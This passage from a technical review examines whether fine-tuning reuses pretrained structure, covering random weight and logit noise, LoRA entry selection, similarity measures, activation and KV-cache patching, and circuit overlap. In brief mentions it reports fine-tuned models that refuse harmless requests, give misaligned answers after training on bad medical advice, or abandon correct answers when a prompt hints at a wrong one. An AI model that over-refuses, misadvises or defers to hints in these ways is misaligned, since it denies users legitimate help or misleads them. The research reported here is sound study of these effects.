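With the measured weights, the smallest model receives nearly as much noise per output as the 7-billion-parameter model and more than the 1.5-billion one. After pooling, it receives about twice as much as either. Part of its failure at σ = 0.005 could come from weights that are unusually small for its width. A single median for a whole model is a crude measure, and it would be better to compare the disturbance with each matrix's output on real text. Until someone does that, the confound could bias the comparison in either direction.

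Even if larger models tolerate the noise better, they may not need smaller changes. Noise of 0.005 per weight is about 250 times the size of the DPO update that Shiromani measured in OLMo-2-1B. Testing whether larger models need smaller changes would require varying σ to find the smallest value at which the density reaches some fixed level. If that value, corrected for width and weight size, fell as models grew, useful changes would be closer to the starting weights in larger models.

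### Noise of other sizes

Gan and Isola report density at only one σ, but they used smaller values (0.001, 0.002 and 0.003) in RandOpt, a method that uses random perturbations instead of training. RandOpt generates up to 5,000 perturbed models, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers.

At these smaller values, noise was useful even in the smallest model. RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-0.5B from 39.9% to 54.1% on GSM8K, where none of its 500 perturbed versions had matched the original at σ = 0.005. Some of this improvement comes from the vote, so the score is weak evidence about the density itself. But a vote among 50 badly damaged models would presumably not have worked, which suggests that the density of zero at σ = 0.005 was largely due to too much noise.

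Gröger and colleagues repeated the search with noise suited to each model. For nearly all of their 18 models, they tried six noise sizes on GSM8K, which they set by how far the noise moved the hidden vectors. At each size, they drew 300 perturbed models, scored them on 32 problems, and retested the best 20 on 64 others. They counted a perturbed model as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 points in the retest.

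They found experts in 12 of the 18 models. The share of the 20 finalists that qualified was 87% in Qwen2.5-3B, 25% in Qwen2.5-7B, and at most 3% in the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions. The gap between the smallest models and the 3-billion one therefore remained when the noise was suited to each model. This is evidence that the density trend isn't only a result of using the same σ for every model. But the share didn't keep rising with size, and it was 12% in the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B. A strong model has less room for a 10-point gain, and the share of finalists isn't the same quantity as solution density, so these results don't settle what happens above 3 billion parameters.

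Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) point out in *Modular Norm RandOpt* that changes of equal size in different parts of a network can have unequal effects on its function. They scaled the noise in each weight matrix by its spectral norm, with further adjustments for the matrix's role and sensitivity. With 100 perturbations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the resulting vote solved 37.8% of Countdown problems, compared with 34.4% when they used the Frobenius norm instead. This comparison covers only one model, so it doesn't show how the density trend would look with the same correction at every model size.

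### Similar gains without changing any weights

RandOpt's success seems to support the idea that experts lie close to the pretrained weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains but obtained most of them without perturbing the whole model. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% on its own and 90.8% with noise in every weight. Noise in a single block recovered much of that improvement, and noise in any one component of the first block, such as an attention matrix, recovered at least 85% of it.

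Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and altered the logits, the scores a language model gives every word fragment in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. They added a random number to each fragment's logit and used the same numbers for every question and every step of the answer. The model always picked the fragment with the highest resulting score. In one version of the model, for example, "so" might always get a slight boost over "therefore". As in RandOpt, they drew many versions, kept the 50 that did best on 200 examples, and took a vote among their answers.

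The table compares the methods under Gan and Isola's original protocol, with 5,000 random versions of each kind. The last column shows the result of a vote over 50 answers sampled with some randomness from the unmodified model.

| Model | Task | Original | Noise in weights | Noise in logits | Vote over samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 44.3% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
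| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 60.4% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 81.0% | 87.9% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |

Logit noise and weight noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was better in three and worse in three, but never significantly worse on a reasoning task. Voting over ordinary samples matched RandOpt in many cases, though the weaker models did worse on Countdown without the selection step. Gan and Isola had reported 12.8% for ordinary voting with Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, where Dufour and colleagues obtained 56.1%.

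Logit noise doesn't change the weights, so the relative weight change is zero in any norm. If a frozen model can achieve the same gain, then the gain from RandOpt isn't evidence about how far weights have to move, or about how many experts lie within a given distance. The result still supports reuse, because the frozen model's internal computations on any given text are the same as before. But on GSM8K, logit noise improved the three Qwen models by 10, 20 and 7 points in order of size, so this kind of reuse doesn't grow steadily with size.

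Dufour and colleagues also doubt that the selected models are experts in any lasting sense. The best perturbed version of OLMo-3-7B beat the original by 11 points on the Countdown problems used for selection, but by only 2.4 on new ones. In another test on new problems, the original model scored 67.7%, selected versions averaged 69.7%, and random versions without any selection averaged 69.4%. Any solution density measured on a limited set of problems will count some lucky versions as experts. (They also found that averaging the weights of selected versions removed most of the gain. That is weaker evidence, since averaging 50 independent sets of noise leaves only a seventh of the noise.)

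Yoshihara and Hamade found a similar gap between the performance of individual models and that of the vote. On GSM8K, their noise reached the same accuracy as ordinary RandOpt with at least 12 times fewer perturbed models. The higher share of good individual models explained only a 1.2- to 1.8-fold reduction. Most of the rest of the reduction came from how correct answers were spread across the voters, which left fewer problems that none of them could solve. On Countdown, ordinary noise produced more high-scoring individual models than theirs but a worse vote.

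None of this directly tests the density trend. Dufour and colleagues worked mostly at σ = 0.001 with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they accept that useful structure may exist near the pretrained weights. They also argue that small weight noise acts mainly by shifting the logits in proportion to its size. This approximation predicted 90% of the changed word choices at σ = 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. The density measurements used σ = 0.005, so the noise in them had a more complicated effect than a proportional shift. An informative experiment would measure solution density for logit noise at every model size. If that density also rose with model size, the trend would not be specific to weight space.

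### What the improved models do better

Some of RandOpt's gains come from better answer formatting. Gan and Isola measured this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, using a strict marking program that rejects a correct number in the wrong place. RandOpt's vote reached 86.7% accuracy. It newly solved 12.3% of all the problems and corrected the format on another 19.0%, where the original model had already found the right number. So about three-fifths of the newly accepted answers were formatting fixes. Much of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning also came from such fixes.

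The proportion of the gain due to formatting depends on the marking program. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict rules, but Gan and Isola's main results list it at 79.8%. More lenient marking would reduce both the total gain and formatting's share of it.

A chemistry task in the study by Dufour and colleagues shows that a large gain in score can require no knowledge of chemistry. The model has to assign a reaction to one of ten classes. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 6.3%, and both weight noise and logit noise raised it to 31.9%, exactly the score for naming the most common class every time. This gain of more than 25 points would easily count towards solution density.

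Gan and Isola acknowledge that a thicket can consist of answer formats, styles or personalities as well as ways of reasoning. Larger models might have higher density because more of their remaining errors are superficial, even if they needed the same internal changes as smaller models to learn something difficult.

### Behaviours that random noise rarely finds

Gröger and colleagues propose that random weight noise works when it happens to push the hidden vectors into a region where the model shows the desired behaviour. They measured the size of these regions for nine behaviours by scaling and rotating the vectors of a trained shift adapter until the behaviour weakened. Then they searched for the same behaviours by adding random noise to the weights.

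Experts appeared in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and they were more common where the regions were wide. The search found none in the quarter of combinations with the narrowest regions and succeeded 17% of the time in the quarter with the widest.

The GSM8K experts also partly matched a shift adapter trained on that task. The experts' changes to the hidden vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.23 with the adapter's, and the adapter solved 1.36 times as many of an expert's newly solved problems as chance would predict. When Gröger and colleagues trained new shift adapters on the experts' answers, the new adapters recovered 48% of the experts' improvement. New adapters trained on the original adapter's answers recovered 92% of its improvement.

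If this explanation is right, solution density measures how wide a target is, and is weak evidence of whether the model already has the capacity. Random noise produced no expert at answering in French, talking like a pirate or acting as a grumpy critic in any of the 18 models, but trained shift adapters could produce all three behaviours with the models' weights frozen.

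## Testing reuse on activations, outputs and circuits

Training that can change only randomly chosen weights can fail to produce a behaviour, just as random noise can. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) compared small updates to random parts of a LoRA adapter with small updates to selected parts. Both had similar norms, but only the updates to selected parts made Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics.

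### Similar norms, different effects

They froze LoRA's matrix A at its random starting values and trained only some entries of B, 10,000 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 50,000 in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. In some runs they picked the entries at random. In others they ran 50 training examples through the unchanged model and picked the entries with the largest average squared gradient. They trained each model for 2,000 steps with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics.

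The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. It also shows the KL divergence between the trained model's next-word probabilities and the original's, which is zero if they are identical.

| Model | Before | Random entries | Selected entries | Ordinary LoRA | KL, random | KL, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4% | 18.8% | 42.2% | 41.4% | 0.004 | 0.283 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.2% | 62.6% | 0.012 | 0.240 |
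| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 55.2% | 76.0% | 74.6% | 0.008 | 0.154 |

The selected updates changed the predictions 20 to 70 times as much. Sehanobish and Lovering measured the norm of B, but the comparison also holds for the weight update BA. The frozen rows of A have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular, so the Frobenius norm of BA is close to a fixed multiple of the norm of B.

Their explanation is that successive gradients in reinforcement learning point in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.04 on these problems. Most entries therefore drift without a consistent direction and can move some distance without contributing to learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the similarity was 0.61 to 0.85, and choosing entries at random worked nearly as well as selecting them. After instruction tuning, for example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model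 averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks with random entries and 62.1% with selected ones.

The model, its width and the training data are the same within each row of the table, so none of the width baselines can explain the gap. An update's norm alone can't show whether the update has any effect.

Model size may not explain why the larger models seem to change less in the last column, because the runs also differed in other ways. The smallest model had a LoRA rank of 32 instead of 8, a fifth as many trained entries, and a different version of the training objective. The assumption that steps cancel equally at every size is also doubtful, given the gradients. On GSM8K, the share of the gradient that remained after the researchers summed successive steps was 0.34, 0.22 and 0.78 in the three models, in order of size.

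### Changes in hidden vectors

The relative change in a hidden vector, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖, is a more direct measure than weight distance. Here h is the base model's vector and h′ is the fine-tuned model's vector for the same text. If fine-tuning changes each entry by the same proportion in small and large models, this ratio stays constant as width grows. For example, if a vector's entries are all about 1 and each changes by 0.1, the ratio is 10% at every width.

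A few coordinates in a language model's hidden vectors can be hundreds of times larger than the rest and can dominate this ratio. Suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 and doesn't change, while all the others change by 10% as before.

| Width | Relative change, all coordinates | Relative change without the large one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 4,096 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 16,384 | 1.3% | 10% |

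The measure's rise with width is now an artifact. It would fall instead if the large coordinate grew faster than √n. One remedy is to divide each coordinate's change by that coordinate's typical size before averaging. Another is to report the result with and without the few largest coordinates.

The output layer can also distort the comparison. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, analysed the start of fine-tuning in text classifiers. In their approximation, doubling the norm of the output layer doubles the change in the features but quadruples the resulting change in the output scores, so the features move half as far for a given change in the scores. A larger model with a larger output-layer norm could therefore show less change in its hidden vectors while its answers changed just as much.

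CKA, which Billa used to compare tables of similarities between texts, has a bias that depends on width. With N texts and n independent coordinates of size 1, each table has N diagonal entries of about n, because every text resembles itself, and about N² other entries of about √n. The squared diagonal entries sum to Nn² and the others to N²n. The diagonals always agree, so two completely unrelated sets of vectors get a CKA of about

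n ÷ (n + N)

With Billa's 290 texts, this gives the following.

| Width | CKA of unrelated vectors | Largest apparent change (1 − CKA) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2,048 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

A researcher who used the same texts at every size could conclude that wider models change less, even if fine-tuning had scrambled every model. The bias is smaller with real hidden vectors because they vary mostly along a limited number of directions. With 50 effective directions, unrelated vectors would score about 0.15. The usual correction leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the centring to match, so unrelated vectors score about zero on average. Using many more texts than dimensions also works.

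Even a well-normalized measure of a change's size does not show what the change contains. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their hidden vectors. When they scaled up this average and added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden vectors, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking mentioned cake when asked for a joke about a physicist.

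So part of the change was a constant shift towards the training topic, similar to the shared part that Gröger and colleagues found in LoRA updates. But the researchers suspect that this shift is a form of overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed it. Reuse found in narrow fine-tuning may therefore be weak evidence of reuse in broad post-training.

### Changes in outputs

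KL divergence is calculated only from the models' output probabilities, so their width and depth don't enter the formula. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.25, the first model's probability is higher by a factor of two, or one bit. KL divergence averages these differences, weighting each word by the first model's probability for it. Dividing by the number of bytes in the text (roughly the number of letters, in English) makes models comparable even if they split words into different fragments.

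*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates this divergence on 10,000 texts for many pairs of models, including 66 that pair a base model with its fine-tuned version.

| Pair of models | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same small model, different random starting weights | About 0.1 |
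| Base and fine-tuned | 0.40 (median) |
| Original and 8-bit version | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pair of the same type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 (median) |

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits changed its outputs about as much as fine-tuning typically did, although the model learns nothing from rounding. The researchers don't group the fine-tuned pairs by model size, so we can't tell from the 0.40 whether larger models change less. They also estimate KL from how much the difference between two models' log-probabilities for a whole text varies from text to text, so their values aren't comparable with those of Sehanobish and Lovering.

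The first row shows why similar outputs don't establish a shared mechanism. The outputs of its two models, both copies of Pythia-410M, are closer to each other than most fine-tuned models' outputs are to their base's, but neither model inherited any computation from the other. They may have learned similar mechanisms independently, or different mechanisms that give similar predictions.

Models with equal scores can still produce different outputs. In the placement experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model with selected entries solved about as many problems as the one with ordinary LoRA. But the KL divergence between the two was 0.180, more than the 0.154 between the selected-entries model and the base model.

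Kishino and colleagues also tracked Pythia models late in pretraining. The squared distance the weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps at every model size. KL divergence grew much more slowly, as a power of the number of steps, and the exponent rose with model size from 0.15 at 410 million parameters to 0.33 at 6.9 billion. Ten times as many steps would multiply the KL divergence by 1.4 in the smallest model and 2.1 in the largest. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, the same growth in weight distance comes with more growth in output change in larger models.

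### Patching activations between two models

Activation patching copies part of one run's internal state into another run to see what that part does. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version takes five steps:

1. Choose a prompt on which the models differ, such as an English question that the fine-tuned model answers in German.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on it and save the output of one component, such as an attention head (a unit that brings in information from other positions in the text).
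3. Run the base model on the same prompt, replacing that component's output with the saved one. The rest of the base model runs as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer moves. If the probability of a German answer is 2% in the base model, 92% in the fine-tuned model and 65% after patching, the patch recovers (65 − 2)/(92 − 2), or 70%, of the difference.
5. Patch in the other direction, from base to fine-tuned, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

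If step 4 works, the base model's later layers were already able to turn the patched activation into the behaviour. This is evidence of reuse only in those layers, because fine-tuning may have built new computations to produce the activation.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used LoRA to fine-tune three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. They then exchanged the KV cache, which is everything a model's attention layers store about the text so far, between the base and fine-tuned models. Behaviours such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly appeared in the base model when it was given the fine-tuned model's cache, and mostly disappeared from the fine-tuned model when it was given the base model's. Harmful behaviour partly transferred. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model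 gave none on its own, but gave them 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache.

By contrast, skills such as extracting records into a structured format and parsing sentences generally didn't transfer to the base model, even when it was given the fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt. The fine-tuned weights had to be active while the model wrote its answer. This is weaker evidence for reuse than the German result, though it doesn't rule out that the new weights only strengthen something the base model already had.

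The result also depends on what is patched. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), fine-tuning improved a model's accuracy, and the researchers tried to transfer the gain by patching a periodic structure in its activations. This raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching a small set of directions along which the original and fine-tuned models differed most raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Someone who had tried only the first patch might have concluded that the change was spread throughout the network.

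### Do fine-tuned models keep their circuits?

A circuit is the set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), an influential early study, Prakash and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models reuse the base model's circuits. They studied entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned versions of it. The fine-tuned models used largely the same circuit as the base model but performed the task better with it.

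Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that such studies used tasks the base models could already do, so they chose arithmetic tasks with more to learn. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on one of these, addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 18% to 79%. They scored every connection by its estimated effect on the output, kept the top 5% as the circuit, and repeated this throughout fine-tuning. Most components stayed in the circuit, but the connections changed two to three times as much as the components did. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit by rewiring.

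Some of that contrast comes from how components are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does. If a component has 10 connections in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces each with a 50% chance, the chance that it loses all 10 is about one in a thousand. Almost all such components would therefore remain in the circuit even though about half of their connections had changed. So a high overlap in components is weak evidence of reuse, and the change in connections deserves more attention.

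In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested reuse by changing activations inside models. They studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example "I think the answer is B." In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs from the prompt without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

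They then copied the base model's weights for the most important heads into the post-trained model, including the weights that determine what a head attends to and what it outputs. This should have removed the bias if post-training had built it into those weights, but the model followed hints almost as often as before. Post-training did change how strongly the model responded to hints. The effect of a hint grew in 12 of 13 tests over the last stage of reinforcement learning. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the models from before and after that stage moved each model's response 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

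This is good evidence that a circuit survived post-training, at least for multiple-choice questions. Since the copy left out many other weights, Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training didn't build this particular circuit. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) found something similar in models trained to rely on evidence in the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the models largely used the same attention heads as the starting model. But adding a direction taken from the starting model recovered only 35% of DPO's gain, which leaves most of it unexplained.

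The circuits that fine-tuning can reuse depend on pretraining. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models learned two copying tasks from either balanced or imbalanced data. With balanced data, restoring one attention component recovered both tasks, whereas with imbalanced data the tasks relied more on different components. After being trained to refuse one task, models with shared circuits were more likely to refuse the other as well. Reuse can therefore spread the effects of safety training further than intended.

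Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* against using the base model's circuit as a guide to what training will do. They say that mechanisms found in a model's current weights become out of date as training continues, so they can't reliably show developers which parts to update.

None of this establishes a trend with size. Wang and colleagues used models with 1.4, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, but each came from a different family. Gupta and Gupta repeated their key comparisons at other sizes and in other families, which supports reuse in general more than it supports reuse that increases with size. Gupta and colleagues tested behaviour in models with up to 70 billion parameters and circuits in models with up to 14 billion. In the 70-billion model, the last stage of reinforcement learning didn't change the response to hints, but it also changed the weights 45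 times less than in the 8-billion model, so Gupta and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from the result.

### Thresholds and chance overlap

Circuit measures need baselines as much as norms do. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that the components a search finds can depend on how researchers intervene and how they score the result. The cut-off for including a connection also matters. The table uses figures from Wang and colleagues, who compared circuits for different arithmetic tasks by counting how many of their strongest 100, 500 or 1,000 connections they shared.

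| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step problems, and the merged circuits of their two parts | 69% | 52% | 47% |
| Addition/subtraction, and multiplication/division | 51% | 37% | 36% |
| Addition/subtraction, and number sequences | 42% | 31% | 29% |

Each percentage drops by about a third from the first column to the last, although the circuits are the same. The second row also helps in judging what counts as a high overlap. If two different tasks share half of their strongest connections, a 50% overlap between a base model and its fine-tuned version on one task wouldn't be much evidence of reuse.

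The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the model. If a model has M attention heads and a researcher picks two sets of k at random, each head in the first set has a k/M chance of being in the second, so the sets share k²/M heads on average. The next table uses k = 50, and its last column rescales an observed overlap of 40% so that the overlap expected by chance becomes 0% and perfect agreement stays at 100%.

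| Model | Attention heads | Heads shared by chance | Chance overlap | 40% overlap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 7.4 | 15% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 3.2 | 6% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,560 | 1.0 | 2% | 39% |

If raw overlap is the same at every model size, the overlap corrected for chance rises with size. If the corrected overlap were constant instead, the raw overlap would fall as models grew, and larger models would seem to reuse less.

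Keeping a fixed share of the heads, say 10%, makes chance overlap 10% at every model size, but a larger model's circuit may then include many heads that do very little. Keeping a fixed number of heads may instead leave out heads that matter. Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of hints was spread over more heads in Qwen2.5-14B than in the smaller models, so the top eight would account for less of it. It may be better to take, at each model size, the smallest circuit that recovers a set share of the behaviour, and correct for the overlap expected by chance between circuits that large.

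Chance is also a very low baseline when k is small. Sehanobish and Lovering selected entries for the same model using two different mathematics datasets. The selections shared about 30% of their top 10,000 entries and 36% of their top 500,000. These overlaps are nearly the same, but the first is about 600 times the chance level and the second only 15 times. An upper reference point also helps, such as the overlap between two searches on the same model with different examples, which was 95% in their case.

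### Matched comparison

To find out whether larger models reuse more, a researcher would need models of several sizes from one family, fine-tuned on the same data. The researcher would first tune the learning rate separately at each size, because it affects mechanisms as well as norms. When Loos and Eberle raised the learning rate or trained every weight, their fine-tuned models relied less on the stored activations for habits such as answering in German. A larger model trained at a lower rate relative to its optimum might seem to use a different mechanism for that reason alone.

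The second step is to save each model many times during fine-tuning and choose checkpoints where models of different sizes have similar improvements in loss or similar KL divergence from their base models. The researcher compares circuits, or patches activations between each fine-tuned model and its own base, only after this matching. None of the circuit studies above did all of this.

The choice of what to match can change the result. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a small model's loss from 1.40 to 1.00 and a large model's from 1.10 to 0.90.

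| Matched on | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of 0.20 | 1.20, halfway through its improvement | 0.90, finished |
| Loss of 1.00 | 1.00, finished | 1.00, halfway |
| Half of its own improvement | 1.20, halfway | 1.00, halfway |

If circuits stabilise late in training, the first choice would make the large model's mechanism look more stable, and the second would do the same for the small model's. Matching on KL divergence avoids this problem, but a model's divergence can come mostly from changes in tone or formatting while it learns little of the task. A careful study would report results for more than one kind of match.

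Comparing models after an equal improvement can also hide the effect the researcher is looking for. A larger model may start nearer the target because pretraining already gave it the mechanism, and the matched comparison leaves out that advantage. But starting nearer makes a model change less even if nothing else differs. In Tomihari and Sato's analysis, the first changes to the features are proportional to the remaining error. With plain gradient descent, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 would at first change a quarter as much as one that gives it 0.6. The starting loss therefore belongs in the results next to the matched comparison.

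The test items also need matching. Most of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested could hardly answer questions in chat format, so they gave few correct answers that a hint could change. Comparisons in that format suggested that post-training made four models more susceptible to hints. In plain text, which both the base and post-trained versions could process, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

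One way to equalize the starting points is to teach models something they could not already know, such as the arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables that Gröger and colleagues used. Models of every size would then start close to chance, and differences in how they learned the rule would be easier to interpret. Such a test would tell us less about ordinary fine-tuning, where a large model may differ from a small one mainly in its head start from pretraining.
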